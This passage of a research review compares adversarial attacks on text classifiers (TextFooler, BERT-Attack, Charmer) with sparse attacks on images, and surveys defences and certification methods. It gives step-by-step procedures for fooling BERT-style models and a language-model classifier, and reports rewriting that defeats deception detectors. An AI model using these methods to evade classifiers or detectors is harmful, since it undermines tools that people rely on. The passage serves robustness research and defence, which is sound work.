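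Morris and colleagues tested separately whether people notice the changes. They mixed real and altered sentences from film reviews and asked people which ones a computer had altered. People were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They therefore mistook many altered sentences for real ones, even though the average rating for meaning was below the threshold.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search. A replacement word now needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the old word, up from 0.5, and the whole text needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original. The grammar checker also had to find no new errors. They chose the two similarity thresholds by asking people which altered texts kept their meaning. The table shows the results against BERT. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs, where the model decides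 whether one sentence follows from the other. Nobody rated meaning for these two datasets. The last column gives results for the strict attack without its limit on word similarity.

| Texts | Meaning, original attack | Meaning, strict attack | Success, original | Success, strict | Success, no word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
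| Film review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The limits on meaning caused nearly all of the fall, since dropping only the grammar check raised success by less than two points on every collection. Changes made under the strict limits were also harder to notice, and people spotted them only 58.8 percent of the time.

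This supports the view that text differs from images, since most of the original attack's successes disappear once the words have to be close in meaning. However, the drop in successes overstates how many of them were invalid. A strict threshold also rejects some good synonyms, and an average rating of 3.37 means people accepted some of the texts. The attack could also replace only single words. An attacker who rephrased whole sentences might preserve the meaning and succeed more often, so the low rates don't show that BERT is robust to every harmless rewording.

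The examples that remain are convincing. One review sentence began "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." When the strict attack changed "film" to "films", BERT's label switched from negative to positive, a change no reader would make. Text therefore does have adversarial examples that change the model's prediction but not the true label, though they are much rarer than the early success rates suggested.

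The ratings also measure meaning, which is not quite the same as the true label. Changing "riveting" to "entertaining" in a review shifts the meaning, but the label stays positive. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

This difference may explain why two studies of GeneticAttack seem to disagree. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the attack, reports that people still classified its altered texts correctly, while Morris and colleagues found that it preserved meaning poorly. Both findings can be true if people can tell a review's verdict from the unchanged words. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) is less favourable to text attacks in general. It reports that human judges often found the altered texts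 unnatural, and that the changes often did not properly preserve the original label.

One pair of studies allows a direct comparison of label loss. People's accuracy fell by six points on the Yelp reviews that Kuleshov and colleagues altered, and by about five on the digits that Papernot and colleagues altered. The inputs and designs differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows that a text attack with careful limits on word choice can preserve the true label about as well as a sparse attack on small images.

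### Edits that are meant to change the answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, collected small edits that change the right answer on purpose. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to one test example, usually with different correct labels. For an example x, the experts choose from

all pairs (x′, y′) with d(x, x′) < ε

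where x′ is an altered input, y′ is its true label, d is some distance and ε is a limit. For text, Gardner and colleagues don't calculate d. They let experts judge what counts as a small but meaningful edit.

Some of the edits change the correct answer by replacing a single word. In a sentence saying that an astronaut followed a normal career path "once" NASA picked her, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. Changing "worn" to "banned" in a question about school uniforms turns an argument against the proposal into an argument for it. In a task that asks whether a sentence describes a pair of photographs, changing "two" dogs to "three" makes a true sentence false.

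Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as almost the opposite of adversarial examples. The experts also write their edits without consulting a model, so that the test doesn't depend on one model's quirks.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" covers ten collections of language tasks. To make a contrast set, experts edit a test example in small ways that usually change the correct label. Models did worse on these sets than on the original tests, by up to 25 percent. A stricter measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the model answers every example correctly. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of getting each example right would pass a set of four only 66 percent of the time. A failed set shows that the model missed a change that matters, but a model could pass and still miss others, because the experts can't write every possible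 edit.

Experts could usually produce about 1,000 label-changing edits to ordinary text in a week of one person's work, so such edits are evidently easy to find. They were harder to find for images of digits, where Tramèr and colleagues needed several minutes of computing per digit and still failed on nearly half.

Both groups trace the models' mistakes to gaps in the data. The digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, and a digit with many bright pixels is fairly likely to be an 8. A model can score well by using that pattern, even though having many bright pixels isn't what makes a digit an 8. In SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other, so a model can use them to guess the answer without understanding either sentence. When an edit changes the right answer but leaves such a clue in place, the model's answer may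 stay the same.

The astronaut sentence needed only one new word, but a long review often repeats its verdict. To turn a negative film review positive, Gardner and colleagues rewrote several phrases, changing "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones and a failed connection with the audience to a deep one.

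## How large an edit does text need?

An attacker limited to changing one percent of a text's words can replace two words in a 200-word review, but none in a text shorter than 100 words. In a 20-word message, replacing a single word changes five percent of the text. Photographs allow much smaller edits, since one pixel is only 0.002 percent of a 224 by 224 picture.

The share of a text that an edit changes also depends on whether it is measured in characters or words. A 20-word sentence has a little over 100 characters, so changing one letter alters about one percent of the characters but five percent of the words.

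### Equal shares, unequal choices

Even when they change the same percentage of the input, attackers on text and images have very different numbers of possible edits. Suppose each word has 50 possible substitutes and each pixel can take eight extreme colours. An attacker who replaces two words of a 200-word review can choose any of 19,900 pairs and replace each pair in 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways, which gives nearly 50 million possible edits.

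| Input | Positions changed | Share | Possible edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-word message | 1 word | 5% | 1,000 |
| 200-word review | 2 words | 1% | 50 million |
| 200-word review | 10 words | 5% | 2 × 10^33 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 10 pixels | 1% | 4 × 10^32 |
| ImageNet picture | 502 pixels | 1% | about 10^1,672 |

A text attacker must replace about 10 words of the review, or five percent, to have as many choices as one percent of a CIFAR-10 picture offers. Most words also have far fewer than 50 harmless substitutes. If text attacks have to change a larger share than image attacks, part of the reason may be that one percent of a text offers few options. The larger share is therefore weak evidence that a text model is more robust.

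### TextFooler

The best-known measurements come from attacks on BERT in 2019 and 2020. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the model's probability for each label. It works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the true label falls. Rank the words by this importance score, leaving out function words such as "the".
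2. For the most important word, find up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings built to capture synonyms.
3. Keep only the neighbours with the same part of speech.
4. Put each of them into the text, and discard it if the sentence embedding moves too far.
5. If any candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the true label's probability most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

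TextFooler gives a word extra weight if deleting it changes the model's label. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If deleting "plot" lowers that to 0.6, the importance of "plot" is 0.3. If deleting "funny" lowers it to 0.4, the label changes to negative, so TextFooler adds the rise in the negative probability, from 0.1 to 0.6, to the fall in the positive probability. The importance of "funny" is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

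In step 2, Jin and colleagues accept only neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Morris and colleagues later tightened a version that allowed 0.5, so studies of "TextFooler" don't all use the same limits.

### BERT-Attack

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used BERT itself to suggest the replacements. BERT learned language by filling in hidden words, so it can list words that would fit at any position in a text. The attack has four steps:

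1. Hide each word in turn, and rank the words by how far the true label's logit falls.
2. Give the complete text to a BERT model, and take its most probable words at every position.
3. Discard function words and, for sentiment tasks, known antonyms.
4. Try the candidates for the most important word. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise, keep the most harmful candidate and move on to the next word.

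Step 2 doesn't hide any words from BERT, because BERT would then suggest words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the attack combines suggestions for each piece. Ten suggestions for each of three pieces give 1,000 combinations, and the attack keeps the ones BERT scores as most natural.

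The table gives the accuracy of BERT classifiers in percent, before and after each attack. The word counts are the reported shares multiplied by the average length, so they are approximate. For SNLI and MNLI, the attacks changed only the second sentence of each pair.

| Texts | Average words | Before | After TextFooler | Words changed | After BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
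| SNLI | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5%, 1 or 2 | 7.4 | 12.4%, 1 |
| MNLI | 11 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2%, 2 | 7.9 | 8.8%, 1 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0%, 9 | 10.6 | 15.4%, 7 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6 | 6.6 | 12.8%, 20 | 5.1 | 4.1%, 6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1%, 13 | 11.4 | 4.4%, 9 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7%, 104 | 15.5 | 1.1%, 10 |

BERT-Attack needed to change a much smaller share of longer texts. A fake-news article is about 20 times as long as an item from AG's News, but the attack changed only about 10 words in the article, compared with 7 in the news item. The share also falls in larger images. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, but an attacker needs to change only about 50 pixels, compared with about 10 for CIFAR-10.

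Longer reviews need a smaller share of their words replaced, which is what we would expect if small effects add up in text as they do in images. But Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model bases its decision about a long review on a few keywords. The number of words to replace would then stay about the same however long the review was, so the share would fall. The falling share is therefore consistent with text and image edits working the same way, but doesn't prove that they do.

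TextFooler fits the pattern less well, since it changed an average of more than 100 words per article in the fake-news dataset. Jin and colleagues found that the attack could easily make the model label a real article as fake, but had much more trouble doing the reverse. The average therefore probably combines two quite different kinds of article.

All these word counts are upper bounds on what an attacker needs. Both attacks follow a fixed order and never restore a word, so a replacement stays even if later ones make it unnecessary. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, point out that replacing the first and third words in the ranking may succeed when replacing the first three fails. Their attack tests more combinations and can replace two-word phrases as a unit. In one 39-word news item about executives' pay, it changed an LSTM's label from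 Business to Sci/Tech by replacing "New York" with "Empire State", which is two words, or five percent of the text.

The attacks would need more edits, or would fail, if every edit had to preserve the meaning. Human accuracy on MNLI pairs fell from 90 to 70 percent after BERT-Attack altered them, and Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler rarely succeeded.

### One or two characters

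Character edits keep the meaning more easily, and a strong attack needs very few of them. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a black-box attack called Charmer. It treats insertions, deletions and replacements as one kind of edit by adding empty slots before, between and after the characters. "Hello" then has 11 positions, five with letters and six empty. Charmer inserts a character by filling an empty slot and deletes one by emptying a filled slot.

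For a text of n characters and an alphabet of a characters, the number of single edits is at most

(a + 1) × (2n + 1)

With 26 letters, a 100-character message has at most 27 × 201 = 5,427 single edits, fewer than the 8,192 one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 picture. Two edits allow about 30 million. Charmer avoids testing them all:

1. Put a space at each position in turn (or delete the space already there), and record how far the margin falls.
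2. Keep the 20 positions where it falls most.
3. Try every character at those positions, and make the edit that leaves the lowest margin.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit, which is 20 edits for AG's News and 10 for the other collections.

On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, Charmer changed BERT's label for every sentence, using an average of 1.47 character edits. TextFooler succeeded on 95.16 percent of the sentences, but its word replacements amounted to an average of 17 character edits. On the longer AG's News items, Charmer succeeded 98.51 percent of the time with an average of 3.68 edits.

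A single-character edit was enough to mislead BERT on 64.02 percent of the SST-2 sentences. The average sentence has about 106 characters, so this edit changes slightly less than one percent of them, which is close to the share of pixels that attacks on small images need to change. The same edit affects about five percent of the words. BERT processes text as tokens, which can be words or parts of words, and a misspelling can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. A one-character edit may therefore change more of the model's input than it seems to.

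Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small language model from 2023, which they prompted to classify each sentence. A faster version of Charmer changed the model's label for 95.47 percent of the SST-2 sentences with 2.55 edits on average, so using a general language model as the classifier gave little protection.

### Edits that nobody searched for

All these attacks search for an edit that harms a particular model. Ordinary typos test a model differently, because nobody chooses them for their effect. Jin and colleagues measured part of the difference by using TextFooler to replace the same share of words at random positions. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

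| Texts | Before | Most important words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| AG's News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

Choosing the positions at random removed most of the damage, although the attack still searched for the most harmful substitute at each position. Fully random edits do even less damage. In an experiment by Kuleshov and colleagues, such edits lowered accuracy on Yelp reviews by only 0.2 points.

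An attack that targets words in a poor order can partly make up for it by replacing more of them. Li and colleagues tested this with BERT-Attack on MNLI. When the attack started with the most important words, it lowered accuracy to 7.9 percent and changed 8.8 percent of the words. In random order, it lowered accuracy to 20.2 percent and changed 12.2 percent. When it started with the least important words, it lowered accuracy to 27.2 percent and changed 15.0 percent.

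The difference between random changes and ones found by a search matters just as much for pixels. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on images of digits, random noise did far less damage than much smaller perturbations found by a search. In the idealised calculation behind GRS, a random set of 20 pixels almost never worked. Su and colleagues' random search, which succeeded with one pixel, still counts as a search because it kept the best of many tries.

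Comparing text with images can mislead if only one of the attacks searches for effective edits. *Evasion Attacks* describes a gradient attack that changed each pixel of MNIST digits by up to 0.3 of the brightness range and lowered a network's accuracy from 98.63 to 0.41 percent. For text, the experimenters applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, including writing "netw0rk" for "network", inserting extra spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. In the examples shown, none of these edits made the classifier accept a message it had recognised as spam. One message it had missed became easier to detect after editing.

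The paper concludes that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or text. However, the pixel changes were found by search and the text edits were not, and Charmer's results suggest that this difference could explain much of the gap. A fair test would use search for both kinds of change or for neither.

### Current language models and ordinary noise

Recent tests of large language models mostly use edits of the second kind. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice collections in four ways:

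- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, or split and merge words.
- Padding puts characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the question.
- Added context includes a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases change the vocabulary, the grammar or both.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the eight models lost under the worst edit in each group, averaged over the six collections.

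| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Padding, which leaves every word of the question unchanged, lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 21 points. Most models lost less than one point on paraphrased questions, even though a paraphrase can replace much of the wording. But the paraphrases may have been unusually easy, because another language model wrote them and could have made the wording more standard.

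The figures for GPT-5 come from its August 2025 version with very little reasoning, so they probably understate what the model can do when it reasons for longer. Choosing the worst edit in each group is also a mild form of search, but it picks one type of edit for a whole collection, whereas Charmer fits the edit to each question.

Romanou and colleagues also report that such edits can account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They give each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and then split the variance in two:

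total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard. The second part is above zero only when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

A high score can come from just a few unstable answers. Suppose a model always answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other five right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 97.5 percent, so the total variance is 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.0244. The average variance within a question is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 51 percent of the total. The score can also include chance variation between runs, because the researchers ran each test only once.

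A count of changed answers is easier to interpret. *perturber* (Tran, October 2026) describes a library of 68 edits meant to preserve meaning and previews results on ARC-Challenge, a collection of 1,172 science questions. The edits changed only the questions, not the answer options. One edit, which swaps easily confused words such as "to" and "too", changed around 50 answers on each model tested, or about 4 percent. Some questions may contain no such words, so the rate among altered questions could be higher.

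Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. The same edit lowered accuracy by only 0.85 points on average, or about 10 questions. If all 50 changes were between right and wrong answers, about 30 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became right. Realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.30 points, stretched words such as "sooo" by 1.88, and doubled spaces by 0.34.

In one example, a model correctly chose wind as the answer to "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" It chose snow when the first "of" was changed to "off", which added one letter to a 54-character question. Tran picked this example to illustrate the effect, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often. The paper doesn't name the models or give an exact count for each, so 50 in 1,172 is only a rough estimate.

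### From a few percent to nearly all

A model that changes 4 percent of its answers after a random edit could still be very weak against an attacker who searches through many edits. Suppose each harmless edit had an independent 4 percent chance of changing the answer to a given question. An attacker who tried 25 edits would succeed 1 − 0.96^25, or 64 percent, of the time, and one who tried 50 would succeed 87 percent of the time. Real edits aren't independent, because the answers to some questions tend to change repeatedly while others rarely change, so the true figures would be lower. But an attacker can also combine edits and keep the ones that help. TextFooler made an average of 1,134 queries for each IMDB review.

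The accuracy losses of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 therefore measure how the models handle careless typing. They give little indication of how many characters an attacker would need to change to fool these models. Charmer's success against Llama 2 is only indirect evidence of that number, because Llama 2 is much older and smaller.

Aiming an edit at a model can matter even when the attacker rewrites the whole text. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had a language model rewrite invented personal stories to seem true. Classifiers that sorted true stories from invented ones were right 51 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the rewriting was aimed at them, and 63 to 78 percent of the time when it wasn't.

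## Do defences and proofs carry over from pixels to words?

Nearly all the attack results so far come from models with no defence, or with a defence against dense perturbations. Defences built for sparse changes test the comparison with text more directly. If such a defence assumes only that most positions are unchanged, it should work for tokens as well as pixels.

### Training on sparse attacks

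Adversarial training alternates between attacking the training images and adjusting the network's weights to lower the error on the altered ones. Zhong and Liu made a version called sparse adversarial training by using sparse PGD as the attack. They also made a variant based on TRADES, an existing method that keeps the original image in the calculation:

training error = error on the original image + weight × difference between the outputs for the original and altered images

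The added term rewards the network for giving both images the same answer, and the weight sets how much this counts compared with getting the original right.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports tests of one network of each kind on CIFAR-10. Both networks had trained on perturbations of up to 120 pixels, or 12 percent of the picture, and the tests allowed changes to up to 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

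| Attack | Sparse adversarial training | TRADES variant |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse PGD, two versions | 75.4 and 75.0 | 84.0 and 80.5 |
| σ-zero | 78.4 | 85.8 |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2 | 61.4 |
| GRS | 34.8 | 58.0 |
| GRS and the ensemble together | 31.9 | 56.3 |

Testing with sparse PGD alone would have put these networks' robust accuracy at 75 to 84 percent, but the real figures are at most 32 and 56 percent. On both networks, the predicted and real effects of changing a new pixel were negatively correlated (−0.29 and −0.13), so an attack that relied on the gradient tended to choose bad pixels. Training against sparse PGD plausibly caused this, because a network can defeat that attack either by resisting sparse changes or by having a misleading gradient. GRS had the same problem when it accepted every proposal without checking the margin, leaving 87.2 percent of images correctly classified on the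 TRADES network.

The training still gives real protection, since the nine networks trained on dense perturbations kept only 3 to 12 percent under GRS at the same budget.

This kind of training can be used for text, but the gains are modest. HotFlip uses gradients to find real replacements, and people have trained on those. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, therefore go too far when they argue that the training doesn't carry over because it relies on gradients and words are discrete. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, compared several kinds of training on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy under attack in percent.

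| Training | AG's News, TextFooler | AG's News, BERT-Attack | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Dense noise on the embeddings | 22.3 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| HotFlip replacements | 21.3 | 26.8 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| Most harmful synonyms | 23.7 | 39.1 | 9.6 | 16.9 |

On SST-2's film-review sentences, dense noise did not help, while real word replacements helped a little. The gains were much smaller than those from sparse training on images. This may be partly because the image attacks could change at most 20 pixels, while the text attacks could replace a large share of the words, sometimes changing the meaning.

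Adding altered IMDB reviews to the training data raised accuracy under attack only from 8 to 35 percent, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the number of possible edits. With their substitution lists, the median review has 10^31 altered versions. But the number of edits can't by itself explain why text differs from images, because a CIFAR-10 picture has more than 10^41 possible sets of 20 pixels to change, before counting the possible colours.

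### Voting on copies with most pixels hidden

Training can always turn out weaker than it looked once a better attack appears. A certificate doesn't have this problem. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get one by replacing the classifier with a vote:

1. Pick v of the image's d pixels at random and hide the rest.
2. Classify this copy with a network that has trained on such copies.
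3. Repeat with thousands of new random choices, and return the label with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker changes k pixels. If a copy shows none of them, it is identical to the copy of the original image with the same pixels visible, so its vote stays the same. Only copies that show at least one changed pixel can change their vote. Their share is

Δ = 1 − (d − k choose v) / (d choose v)

The fraction is the number of ways to choose v pixels that all miss the changed ones, divided by the number of ways to choose any v pixels. If the right label has a share p of the votes on the original image, it keeps at least p − Δ on the altered one. The label is therefore safe whenever

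p − Δ > 0.5

For an MNIST digit, d is 784. With v = 45 visible pixels and k = 8 changed ones, the fraction is

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 = 0.622

so Δ is 0.378. If at least 87.9 percent of the copies vote for the right digit, no change to any 8 pixels can alter the result, whatever the new colours are. For 9 pixels the requirement rises to about 91.5 percent.

Counting the votes of all possible copies is infeasible, so Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 of them and use a cautious lower bound. The guarantee for an image therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The table shows the settings that certified the most pixels. The certified number holds for at least half of the test images, with misclassified images counted as failures.

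| Images | Visible pixels | Certified pixels | Share of image | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 8 | 1.0% | 96.72% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7 | 0.7% | 78.25% | 93.02% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16 | 0.03% | 61.00% | 76.15% |

On MNIST this defence can guarantee the result against changes to one percent of the pixels, with a small loss of accuracy. On photographs the guarantee covers a far smaller share, because the network needs to see more pixels. If each copy shows the network v pixels and an attacker changes a small share s of the image, a copy contains none of the changed pixels with a probability of about (1 − s)^v. That probability has to stay above one half even when the vote is unanimous, so s must be below about 0.69/v. The size of the picture hardly affects this limit.

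When each copy of an ImageNet photograph shows 1,000 pixels, the defence can certify the classification against at most 34 changed pixels. The median for correctly classified images was already 33, so more confident votes would barely raise it. To certify against changes to one percent of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, or 502 pixels, each copy could show at most 68 pixels, and the network would have to recognise the object from those.

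### Hiding words instead of pixels

RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, comes closest to a direct transfer from images to text, and they credit Levine and Feizi for the idea. It makes copies of a text, replaces random words in each with a mask, and takes a vote over the model's predictions. Text has an advantage here because BERT and RoBERTa already handle texts with gaps.

On AG's News, RanMASK classified 91.1 percent of the items correctly with 90 percent of the words masked. It certified half of them against changes to any 5 words, or about 11 percent of the text. The certified share of the input is much larger than for images because four words are often enough to tell sports from business, while classifying a photograph takes hundreds of visible pixels.

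However, the figure of 5 words rests on a looser rule than the one for images. Zeng and colleagues point out that a copy showing an altered word can take a vote from the right label only if it voted for that label before the change. They therefore subtract β × Δ instead of Δ, where β is the share of those copies that voted correctly. For a 43-word item with 4 visible words and 5 altered ones, Δ is 0.402, and the right label needs only 83.6 percent of the votes instead of the 90.2 percent required under the image rule.

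The idea is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues estimate it by averaging over random positions, which in practice makes it equal to p. Suppose a review has ten words, four of them visible in each copy, and the model votes correctly on every copy that shows the word "superb" and on 75 percent of the others. "Superb" appears in 40 percent of the copies, so the right label gets 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85 percent of the votes. The looser rule gives 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51, which is above half, so it certifies the review against one altered word. But an attacker who replaces "superb" could change the vote on every copy that shows it, leaving the right label with only 45 percent. The certified word counts are closer to estimates than to proofs, although setting β to 1 would restore the proof.

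Sentiment is harder to certify than topic. On SST-2, RanMASK could certify predictions against changes to only 2 words, and accuracy fell from 92.4 percent with light masking to 83.3 percent. At 90 percent masking, accuracy was 49.6 percent, no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues explain that a sentence's sentiment often depends on one or two words, which heavy masking hides in most copies.

The two-word guarantee has a worse problem. The vote doesn't distinguish synonyms from other replacements, so the guarantee also covers changing "like" to "dislike". In a short review, that change can reverse the meaning while the label stays the same, so the guaranteed answer can be wrong. The digit model of Tramèr and colleagues likewise had a valid proof but disagreed with people.

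The masking certificate covers replacements only. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes a version that deletes random words instead of masking them, so it can certify a Levenshtein distance, which also counts insertions and deletions. This version beat RanMASK on four of five collections, with a larger margin on longer texts. On one collection, at the same accuracy, its guarantee covered up to 10^10 times as many altered texts. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results.

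Random masking also does well in attack tests, but those tests partly overstate its robustness. Against TextFooler on AG's News, RanMASK kept 55.1 percent of items correct when it took a vote among masked copies of each text, and 42.7 percent when it averaged their scores. Zeng and colleagues note that voting can mislead attacks that make one change at a time, since a replacement that slightly weakens the right label may not change any vote. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model with random masking did best with a single masked copy and got weaker as the number of copies grew, and takes this as a sign that the robustness came "largely from attack obfuscation". Results for sparse adversarial training were overstated for a similar reason. In both cases, the attack lost the signal that guided it, while many of the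 model's weaknesses remained.

### Proving an ordinary network safe

Hiding pixels changes the classifier and requires thousands of passes through the network for every answer. A verifier instead tries to prove, without changing the network, that no change to k pixels of a given image can alter its label. For an MNIST digit and k = 5, it must rule out about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of pixels.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out possible pixel changes in large groups. Its verifier computes a linear function of the pixels that is never above the network's real margin. The pixel change that lowers this function most is easy to find, because it uses the k pixels with the largest contributions, as in the four-pixel classifier. If the function stays above zero even then, the label is safe. If it doesn't, the label may still be safe, because the function can be far below the real margin,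 so the verifier splits the problem.

In an example with five pixels, an attacker may change any two. The linear function starts at 8.5, and the pixels can lower it by 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1. The worst pair lowers it by 9, to below zero, so there is no proof yet. Pairs that include the third pixel lower it by at most 8, and pairs that include the fourth or fifth lower it by at most 6, so all of these are safe. These three checks rule out nine of the ten pairs and leave only the first pixel with the second. For that pair, the verifier computes a new and usually tighter linear function. If this also fails to give a proof, an exact solver either finds an adversarial image or proves that none exists.

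In general, each case consists of a focus set of pixels and a level, the number of changed pixels that must lie in that set when the attacker uses the whole budget. The verifier can split a case by adding one more pixel that must change, as above, or by dividing the focus set into overlapping smaller sets. With pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 and a level of 2, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs, so three checks can replace six. Two earlier verifiers, Calzone and CoVerD, used only such overlapping sets. Before it starts, FocusBranch tries a sample of cases at each level and picks the plan with the shortest estimated time.

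The table gives results at five pixels, on images of digits and clothing. The strongest earlier verifier is an improved CoVerD that also uses the largest contributions. Candidates are images that the network classified correctly and that σ-zero had not successfully attacked within the budget.

| Networks | Candidates | FocusBranch | Improved CoVerD | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 421 | 87.2% | 42.5% | 0.2% |
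| Five convolutional | 319 | 85.9% | 61.4% | 31.0% |

Of all test images, not just the candidates, FocusBranch proved 61 and 55 percent safe. At six pixels, its success rate on candidates fell to 57 percent, with a limit of half an hour per image on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

Five pixels are 0.6 percent of an MNIST digit, so one percent is only three pixels more, though each extra pixel multiplies the number of possible sets of pixels by roughly 100 to 130. An ImageNet photograph has a billion times as many five-pixel sets as a digit, and about 10^1,219 sets at one percent. The networks in these tests were also tiny, with 384 to 34,688 neurons. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tried only three pixels and ten images, and proved four of the five candidates safe.

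The number of possible positions would be a much smaller problem in text, since a 43-word news item has fewer than a million sets of five words. The difficulty would be computing tight bounds for a large language model. Deng and colleagues tested only images.

### A box around each word's substitutes

The best-known proofs for text limit which replacement words an attacker can use, rather than how many words can change. Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace every word at once, but only with words from a short list of likely synonyms. They draw the list from each word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding built to keep opposites apart, and use a language model to filter out replacements that make the text much less probable.

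Interval bound propagation covers all combinations together. It starts with a box around the embeddings of a word and its substitutes. If "funny" is at (2, 1) and "amusing" is at (1, 2), the box runs from 1 to 2 in both directions. The method then carries these ranges through the network. A sum of two numbers that each lie between 1 and 2 lies between 2 and 4. For a product, the method takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the end points. The last layer gives a range for the margin, and if the whole range is above zero, no combination of substitutes can change the label.

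The ranges include every possible value, but they are wider than necessary. In the example, the two numbers add up to 3 for both words, but the box allows sums from 2 to 4 because it also contains points, such as (2, 2), that match no word. Jia and colleagues reduce this excess by training the network to keep the upper bound on its error low, which also adjusts the embeddings so that the boxes fit more tightly.

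The table gives accuracy in percent under attacks that use the permitted substitutes.

| Training | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 41 |
| With altered texts added | 35 | 71 |
| With interval bounds | 75 | 75 |

These results are much better than those from training text models on attacks, but the models were small, and interval bounds get looser with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds were useless for BERT. The paper's own method, which works on large models, certified 76.45 percent of IMDB reviews and 90.58 percent of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies interval bounds to swapped characters as well as synonyms.

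Interval bounds came from image research on dense perturbations, where every pixel may change slightly. This complicates the view that text edits are sparse perturbations. Allowing any value at up to k positions suits photographs, but for text, allowing every word to change only to one from a short list better preserves the true label. That constraint more closely resembles a dense attack with small steps.

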